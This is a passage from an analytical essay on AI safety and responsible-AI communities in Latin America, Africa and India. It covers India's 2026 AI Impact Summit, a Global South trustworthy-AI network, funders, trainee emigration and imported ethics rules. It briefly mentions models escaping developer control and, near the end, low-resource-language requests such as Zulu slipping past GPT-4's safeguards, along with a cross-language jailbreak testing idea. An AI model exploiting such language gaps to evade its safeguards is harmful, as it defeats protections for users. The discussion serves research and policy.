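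Aneja is the clearest case of someone who moves between the two communities. She appeared on CeRAI's programme with Anthropic. Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026) reports that she also attended a scientific meeting on AI safety in Singapore in 2026 and spoke in Berlin on AI and the fight for social justice. Ravindran also engages with both communities. He gave a talk about AI education and jobs at a Mozilla conference and touched on the role of AI safety institutes, according to Kumar's *Responsible Computing*. DT Next's *IIT-Madras CeRAI’s role invaluable in India AI Impact Summit* reports that he interviewed Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at the summit.

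The two communities' funders overlap less. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports alignment work through EA India, while Google and Ericsson support CeRAI, and the Lloyd's Register Foundation paid for a Digital Futures Lab workshop. Aneja and Ravindran mostly encountered the AI safety community through foreign companies, institutes and scientists. There is much less evidence that they had contact with the Indian students and volunteers who run safety courses.

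### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

Aneja launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the summit on 20 February. Its five founding partners were Digital Futures Lab, CeRAI, the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, the Brazilian institute ITS Rio, and International Innovation Corps. The Global Center on AI Governance's research partners include Google, Meta and the Gates Foundation.

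The network's name varied at its launch. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) contains a transcript of the launch under the session's title, which includes "AI Safety". The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data listed the session as the launch of a network "on AI Safety and Evaluation". From the stage, Aneja announced a name with "Trustworthy AI" in place of "AI Safety".

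Aneja nonetheless described the work as "field building within the Global South around AI safety", and around the institutions needed for trust. The safety camp uses "field-building" mainly to mean recruiting newcomers and training them as researchers. Aneja meant bringing existing organisations together to share expertise and lobby jointly in international forums. She argued that these organisations see how AI is used in practice and can notice dangers that laboratory tests miss.

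She announced five projects for the first year:

| Project | Partners named at the launch | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual benchmarks | Collective Intelligence Project and, probably, the Indian data company Karya | Test models in languages other than English |
| Gender and safety | Gender and Digital Hub; Global Center on AI Governance | Classify gender-related harms and improve the reporting of incidents |
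| Procurement | None | Help governments set standards through what they buy |
| Methods of evaluation | ITS Rio | Develop better methods and study effects on jobs |
| Health information systems | None | Find out whether language models serve doctors and other clinicians |

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave a good example of why such work is needed. Suppose a pregnant woman in Malawi tells a health chatbot, in her own language, that her waters have broken. She should go to a clinic, but Sibande said the phrase translates literally into English as "I have thrown away water", so a model that relies on the literal meaning would miss the emergency. Neither an English benchmark nor a test of the model's fluency in the local language would reveal the mistake, so someone who knows how women there describe labour has to write the test.

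Other speakers broadened the meaning of "safety" further. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, wanted it to cover bias, disinformation and damage to water and the environment. He said benchmarks are not neutral, because whoever writes them decides which harms count. Amir Banifatemi, of the technology company Cognizant, complained that nobody was clear about what safety meant, and that companies would neglect it as long as there was "no penalty of not being safe".

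Thigo also suggested a Global South AI safety report with an "expansive definition" of safety. Three months later, Digital Futures Lab announced one on the network's behalf. It is due before the next summit, in Switzerland in 2027. Its co-chairs are Kalika Bali, listed by CeRAI as a Microsoft researcher, and Vukosi Marivate. They plan to study how AI is spreading, classify harms specific to local conditions and find gaps in existing safety frameworks.

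This was still mostly a plan. In June, Ravindran called the network "unofficial" and said that it had the government's "blessing" but that no country was backing it. At the launch, he had warned that several safety networks were starting at once and needed to coordinate.

### Did the summit sideline safety?

The first international AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit. The 2025 summit was called the AI Action Summit, and India named its own the AI Impact Summit. Cyrus Hodes, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, said in Delhi that the word "safety" was repeatedly missing from the title and, the organisers feared, from the agenda.

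Ravindran answered such complaints in Singh and Ravindran's *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (2026), a podcast from the think tank Carnegie India. He first replied that more than 60% of the summit's events dealt with "issues such as access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". This was an estimate. Critics had said that access had replaced safety, and a figure that combines the two can't show they were wrong. Carnegie India's summary of the episode omits access and describes the 60% as events on safety, trust and collaboration, which makes his case look stronger than it was.

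His second reply was that much of the Global South could use AI to improve basic health care, schools and public services, and that it would be wrong to open that conversation with "a 0.0001 percent existential risk from AI". Organisers in Brazil had also found distant catastrophe a poor way to begin. His argument is reasonable as a guide to running a summit in India, but it assumes that the risk is tiny, which few people who have built careers in AI safety would accept.

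Ravindran was on firmer ground when he pointed to what the summit had produced:

- His working group wrote a guidance note on AI governance, which 22 countries endorsed. It lists the issues that a national policy should address and leaves the answers to each country, because he thought almost none of them would have signed anything stricter.
- The group also planned the Trusted AI Commons, a public collection of tests, data and good practice for places with few resources. It didn't get enough money to develop new tools, so at first it will only gather existing ones.
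- AI companies made commitments to publish data on how people use their models and to test them in more languages. At the network's launch Abhishek Singh, who leads the government's AI programme, said that all of them had agreed. Ravindran said in June that two companies had declined to sign.

The summit clearly covered safety, meaning reliable, fair and well-tested systems. But as Ravindran and Singh described them, none of these results would limit what a company may build or establish what to do if a model escaped its developers' control. Hodes's complaint therefore seems largely right about the subject he cared about most, although it seems wrong about the word "safety", which was used throughout the summit except in its title.

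Even the word "safety" was giving way to "trust". CeRAI's agenda in December 2025 had called the planned collection an "AI Safety Commons". Ravindran explained that trust is broader than safety because AI must also "be seen as safe". But a ministry could use advertising to make people trust a welfare program without making it any safer, and better tests might give them good reason to trust it less.

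### Does loss of control drop out?

The responsible AI groups' own plans are mostly separate from AI safety work. None of the network's five projects is about systems that act against their developers' wishes. In 2026 the network wrote to the United Nations to ask for local testing, independent evaluators, a voice for grassroots groups, and more attention to the environment and the concentration of power. Some safety researchers also worry about the concentration of power, but one can share that worry without believing that AI will ever escape human control.

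A report from the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi warns that the worldwide turn from safety towards innovation could hurt the Global South. The local risks it gives as examples are bias and low digital literacy. Someone at AI Safety Connect could agree with the warning but take "safety" to mean something very different.

The older concern still comes up in Indian discussion. At another summit session, summarised in Digital Watch's *Building Trustworthy AI Foundations and Practical Pathways*, one speaker raised the alignment problem in its simplest form, where a system does literally what someone asks and causes harm. Another speaker discussed risks particular to India.

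Ravindran takes the most capable models seriously. When Nidhi Singh, the podcast's host, asked about systems that can find and exploit software flaws on their own, he said people had not expected them and called the development alarming if India was complacent. He expected automated checks to become a normal part of software testing very soon. He also called handing a job over to AI a safety issue, because he didn't think AI was ready to act independently. This concern is close to the safety camp's interest in oversight, though he came to it by thinking about employment.

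Since two countries control the strongest models, he thought India should try to join them "if at all possible". This remedy would worry many people in that camp. Renan Araújo had warned organisers in poorer countries that a government might speed up if told it was falling behind.

There is a good case for leaving loss of control to others, because testing the most advanced models takes access, computing power and specialists that the network's members mostly lack. Thigo listed access and computing power among the obstacles. The members can find out how a woman in Malawi describes labour far more easily than a laboratory in San Francisco can. Ravindran made a similar point about attention, saying that there are enough people to study emotional dependence on AI without waiting for someone to solve existential risk.

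That division of labour works only if someone in India does the other half. At present, graduates of the safety courses and fellowships are the most likely to do it, but the best-funded of these programmes placed its fellows with organisations in Britain and the United States. If those fellows stay there, Indian officials will mostly hear about AI safety from people who use the term to mean something else. The network's 2027 report will be an early test, because a chapter on loss of control would need authors, and the Indian safety groups are an obvious place to find them.

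## Is the spread of these communities an imposition from outside?

Nobody in Latin America, Africa or India has to join a foreign AI programme. Students apply, organisers volunteer, and a university can refuse to help, as one in Rio did for a time. People who call the spread an imposition are usually objecting to less direct influence. Neto, who supports safety work in Latin America, thinks institutions there are reasonably wary of looking like "appendages of someone else's agenda", because American philanthropy with ties to effective altruism pays for nearly every safety programme. Other complaints concern the people who leave, a quarrel that may have come from abroad, and ethics rules written for richer countries.

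### Who pays, and on what terms

Neto believed that Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, had given roughly $800,000 to build up AI safety work in Latin America, but its published grants total nearly twice that.

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Condor Camp, 2023 | Residential camp for Brazilian students | $301,197 |
| Condor Camp, 2024 | The same | $652,465 |
| AI Futures Fellowship, Mexico City | Research programme on catastrophic risks from AI | $390,155 |
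| Carreras con Impacto | Mentoring and Spanish-language courses | $189,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1,532,817** |

The last grant, Open Philanthropy's *Carreras con Impacto Mentorship Program and Online Courses*, is the most doubtful because its courses cover global catastrophic risks in general and some of the students may live in Spain. Without it, Open Philanthropy's two grants to Condor Camp and one for the Mexican fellowship still total $1.34 million.

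Neto's total also omits some funding, so it is too low. Open Philanthropy's *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales AI Policy Work* records $110,000 for research and diplomacy in both the EU and Latin America. Some of the $6.7 million in Open Philanthropy's *Support for Career Development and Transitions*, which went to individuals around the world from 2022 to 2024, may have gone to Latin Americans too. A higher total strengthens Neto's point about dependence on one donor.

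A group can depend on a donor without taking orders from it, so the terms of a grant are better evidence of control than its size. BAISH, the Buenos Aires hub, lists $60,500 from four funders, none of them Argentine. BlueDot gave $15,000 of this for in-person courses, and the hub has run eight rounds of BlueDot's curriculum. Most of the hub's money has come with a contractual ban on paying salaries, so its directors have donated the money to pay a part-time operations lead and some community managers. These terms make it much easier for the hub to run another imported course than to hire an Argentine to work out a local research agenda.

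The Cape Town fellowship was more explicit. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* describes one of the fellowship's aims as channeling talent into "research domains identified by" the Cooperative AI Foundation. A "wildcard" track allowed other subjects, but only if a donor chose to fund it.

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a member of the team at the largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also argues that past grants of this kind had "large and predictable effects" on people now working in the field. The funder is defending its own programme here, but if the grants changed who entered AI safety, they probably also affected what newcomers worked on.

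The best reply to the charge of imposition is that groups with foreign money have still changed the agenda. AI Safety México added responsible AI to its hackathon, and AI Safety South Africa, which received general support from Open Philanthropy, has its members read writers who reject the premises of AI safety. Open Philanthropy also does not dominate Latin American AI as a whole. Neto found that the largest sums in the region came from the development bank CAF and Amazon's cloud business, and went to LatamGPT for regional capability rather than safety.

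AI ethics groups don't do better on this test. MacArthur and Ford have awarded DAIR $4.5 million, about three times the Latin American total above, although DAIR spends some of that in the United States. If American philanthropy discredits a safety group in Buenos Aires, it also discredits DAIR's African projects. Mozilla's embedded fellowships give local people more say than the Cape Town fellowship did, because the host organisation defines the problem, an arrangement that safety funders could also adopt.

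Rejected applications would help to settle the question. If donors had turned down good proposals on bias or labour and paid similar groups to study alignment, they would clearly have set the agenda. If nobody had sent such proposals, the organisers might share the donors' priorities or might have learned what not to ask for, and only confidential interviews could establish which. The loss of FTX's money in 2022 provides only limited evidence of donors' influence. Several projects narrowed their focus to AI in the following months, but ChatGPT appeared in the same month as FTX's collapse, so the change can't be attributed to the loss of money alone.

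### Where the trainees go

Safety programmes often count participants' departures as successes. Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* cites the programme's record of helping Africans to "join top fellowships" and work at leading AI governance organisations. Eight of the outside placements that BAISH reports were at ML4Good, whose bootcamps last just over a week, so a "placement" does not necessarily mean that someone emigrated.

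There is no good count of the fellows who emigrated. For *Where Do AI Safety Fellows Go*, Christopher Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine advanced fellowships, mostly in Britain and the United States. About 80% seemed to be working in AI safety, but Clay produced that figure quickly and without a formal definition. The profiles also covered only a third to a half of all alumni. If they covered a third, the true share could be anywhere from 27%, if everyone missing had left the field, to 93%, if everyone missing had stayed. Neither extreme is likely, but people who leave a field tend to drop it from their profiles, so the 80% figure may be too high. Clay published no breakdown by home country, which would be the most useful evidence on emigration.

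Araújo reported meeting people from poorer countries who were persuaded by the case for AI safety, emigrated for fellowships and ended up at AI companies doing capabilities research, which makes systems more powerful. Their countries lost them, and by the safety community's own standards their new work may have increased the danger. Araújo had only a few anecdotes, and he noted that the line between safety and capabilities research is often unclear. Clay later estimated that about 30 of the 647 fellows, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. This suggests that the outcome is real but uncommon, though the estimate is subject to the same gaps in the data.

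Araújo also suspected that the most talented trainees would have found opportunities abroad anyway. If so, the programmes deserve little blame for emigration or credit for those careers.

The usual reply is that emigrants can still be useful to the countries they leave. *From Brain Drain to Brain Regain* (Velasco, Levels and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms "brain circulation" and "brain regain" for this, and examines how countries can benefit from the outflow of AI talent. It covers AI workers in general, but ILINA is an example from AI safety. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, was studying for a doctorate at Cambridge when he and his colleagues published their 2024 paper, and one of his co-authors was an ILINA researcher at Strathmore University in Nairobi. This single case doesn't show that most emigrants keep up such work from abroad.

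Organisers in Cape Town want to reverse the flow by bringing researchers to Africa. The Cooperative AI Foundation quotes Leo Hyams, who runs AI Safety South Africa, as saying that the fellowship there proved "we run world-class programmes from Cape Town". It brought ten fellows to the city, but only for three months. A Swiss fellowship on catastrophic risks had already moved to London, and its organisers explained that fellowships alone are a poor way to build a new hub because they are seasonal and don't keep people afterwards. If Switzerland's network was too small, South Africa will find it hard to build a hub without permanent jobs. The Mexico City fellowship had a similar weakness, because much of its appeal, according to *Announcing the ITAM AI Futures Fellowship* (Aristizábal and Fernandez, 2023), was a community of AI researchers who were visiting the city for two months.

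Programmes in AI governance and ethics can more easily prepare people for work that exists at home. Research ICT Africa drew its 2026 fellows from doctoral programmes at Southern African universities. In February 2026, 55 people graduated from a pan-African governance fellowship. Its leader, quoted in allAfrica's *Nigeria*, said the programme's real impact would be in "decisions taken in ministries, agencies, universities, and regulatory institutions across Africa". But the ethics community loses people abroad too. Half of the researchers Radiya-Dixit and Christin interviewed about the term "Global South" worked in North America or Europe.

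Losing an organiser probably does more harm than losing a student. In *Running the Bogota Hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, the organiser concluded that organisers' time had been scarcer than talent or money. One more departure from a pool of 179 applicants would hardly matter, but the group could end if it lost the person who built the website and found the mentors.

Researchers could test this as Condor Camp could have, by recording where fellows and narrowly rejected applicants live and work after one, three and five years. If the rejected applicants emigrated as often as the fellows, the fellowship didn't cause the emigration.

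### The warnings about a cult

The best evidence that hostility to AI safety had spread along with the programmes is Araújo's account of professors in Brazil, India and Mexico who called the field unrigorous and cult-like. He had only anecdotes, and didn't name the professors or say how many there were. Araújo was a recruiter for the field, but he doesn't seem to have been simply defending it, because during the same months he wrote a memo that argued for slowing AI safety's expansion around the world.

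The timing suggests outside influence. FTX had just collapsed, effective altruism was in the news for its scandals, and a professor in São Paulo could read about both in English or Portuguese. If so, the hostility came through the press and not from Condor Camp, which only brought in the students who were warned.

The professors may just as well have reached their own conclusions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* notes that many leading AI safety researchers credit the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, including a long Harry Potter fan fiction, with shaping their decision to join the field. A computer scientist who heard that and saw how much of the field's work appeared on web forums might well doubt its rigour without having heard of Timnit Gebru.

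The professors' reported warnings also differ from the AI ethics camp's main complaint, which is that AI safety distracts from present harms. A professor could think AI safety unscientific without caring about biased policing software. On Araújo's account, the warnings look more like ordinary academic distrust, made worse by a scandal, than like one side of the English-language dispute between AI safety and AI ethics. This reading rests on very little evidence, since he reported only the gist of the warnings.

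Someone could find out by asking those professors what they had read about AI safety, and when. A survey comparing computer science departments with and without a student safety group would be better. If opinions were equally hostile in both, the programmes probably didn't introduce the hostility.

### "Ethics shopping"

Nkwo and Adamu (2024), in *AI “Ethics Shopping” and “Governance Shrinking” in Africa*, complain that AI ethics is imported, much as others complain about AI safety. Those other critics often treat AI ethics as the local alternative. Nkwo and Adamu both work at British universities, and they presented the paper at a global forum on AI ethics in Slovenia.

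"Ethics shopping", a term from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, means picking from the many published sets of principles the ones that justify what a government or company already wanted to do. "Governance shrinking" means roughly that such principles crowd out binding law. The phrase appears to come from Floridi's "ethics shirking", which means doing less ethical work in places where it seems to bring less return.

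Nkwo and Adamu see most African policy on AI as a reaction to events in the West, and complain that many governments rely on "handouts" from the EU, Britain, Canada and large technology companies. Because few African countries can build AI systems at scale, Nkwo and Adamu think a national AI strategy mostly shows that a government is willing to take part in the global conversation. Publishing a strategy gives the government a place in that conversation without requiring anyone to change a product.

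Nkwo and Adamu see AI safety and AI ethics as variants of the same import. They attribute the hope of aligning AI with "universal human values" to Westernisation and globalisation, and they quote the philosopher Daniela Tafani, who dismisses both algorithmic fairness and value alignment as "cargo cult ethics".

Nkwo and Adamu's paper is a short opinion piece with thin evidence. It lists African strategies without comparing any of them with a European text. Mauritius published the first in 2018, three years before the EU proposed its AI Act, so it can't have copied that law, and by their own description it was mainly a plan for economic development. They propose nationalising data, which they expect to draw in local institutions and companies and to produce more suitable technology. But a state that held everyone's data could also use it against critics, as some African governments already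 use face recognition. State control of data also seems hard to reconcile with the "bottom-up" approach they recommend.

Other sources support the general complaint better. *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* (LaForge, 2024) cites a review of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023. Two-thirds came from the United States, Europe or China, and 7% from Latin America and Africa. LaForge warns that licences for AI models and intrusive reporting rules might suit Brussels or Beijing, but could threaten human rights or hold back small companies in Nairobi or Brasília. He also thinks a pause in AI development would entrench the companies that already lead.

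The review measures where rules come from, not whether they fit local conditions. Latin American legislation is a closer test of fit. By Neto's account, several of the bills modelled on the EU's AI Act copy it word for word in places, while the EU has put off its own core rules on high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028. Those rules also assume some power over the companies that supply the systems, and Peru has much less of that power than the EU. But a borrowed text can be a sensible first draft. Brazil's bill went through about a dozen public hearings, and Neto, who is otherwise critical of the copying, considers it much more than a translation.

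Some African governments have set priorities that belong to neither camp. Tech Policy Press' *AGI vs AAI* reports that speakers at the 2025 summit in Kigali kept returning to "use cases" and "AI applications", and that policymakers announced a centre in Rwanda to deploy AI in health care, farming and schools. The underlying worry, which LaForge calls "missed use", is that a poor country will miss out on the benefits of AI while others debate its dangers.

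To judge whether a borrowed rule fits, researchers would need to know what happens after it becomes law. They could count the complaints people bring under it, the systems regulators withdraw and the fines companies pay, then compare copied clauses with those that local legislators wrote. Peru's 2025 regulation would be the place to start because its general AI rules were the first in the region to take effect.

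### Local founders and local risks

Local people started many of these groups. Argentines run the Buenos Aires hub with 16 volunteers, and Kenyans lead ILINA. The Brazilian founders of Condor Camp proposed taking what they called a successful Brazilian model to South Africa, in the Manifund proposal *AI Safety Camp South Africa Condor Camp*.

This makes "imposition" too strong a word for most of the programmes. "Dependence" describes the position of local founders better, because they can still promote an agenda they had little part in writing, and the founders of a small group have less freedom with one possible donor than with five.

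A different reply is that countries without AI laboratories will suffer the consequences of AI anyway. Abungu and colleagues use Myanmar as a precedent. The share of its people with internet access rose from less than 1% in 2011 to about 44% by 2020. This brought information and jobs, but people also used the new platforms to spread hatred and disinformation that worsened ethnic violence. Myanmar had no part in designing those platforms. The example is good, but it supports the AI ethics camp at least as well as the safety camp, because the harm came from ordinary products in a place their makers didn't understand.

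Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan argue in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (2025) that AI risks will probably fall hardest on the states least able to absorb a shock. In 2022 a ransomware attack hit more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica and cost about 2.4% of the country's annual output. They also say that cybercrime cost African countries 10% of their output in 2021, or $4.12 billion, but those two figures can't both be right, because Africa's output is in the trillions. The Costa Rican case is more useful, and AI that can find software flaws would make such attacks easier. A minister there might still reasonably spend the money on backups and security staff before paying anyone to study alignment.

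Exposure is therefore a good reason for a country to have its own experts, but it doesn't determine which risks they should put first. Tombe (2026) concludes in *Priorities for Africa* that Africa is more exposed to harm from AI and has little influence over the technology, so global rules won't be enough without stronger regional and national ones. Either the AI safety or the AI ethics camp could accept that conclusion.

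Language gives local researchers their strongest claim. According to Neto, studies of multilingual safety mostly find that safeguards weaken sharply in languages with little training data and in sentences that mix two languages, and that fixes made in English often fail to carry over. The danger isn't confined to the language's speakers, as with the Zulu requests that got past GPT-4's safeguards, so a Paraguayan who finds a gap in Guaraní also helps people in London. An English-speaking laboratory can't easily do this work itself.

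That gap can change with every new model. Native speakers could write the same harmful requests in English, Zulu, Guaraní and a few mixed forms, and test them on each major release along with harmless requests, which MiJaBench lacked. If the gap stayed wide, AI companies would need these researchers at least as much as the researchers needed foreign grants.
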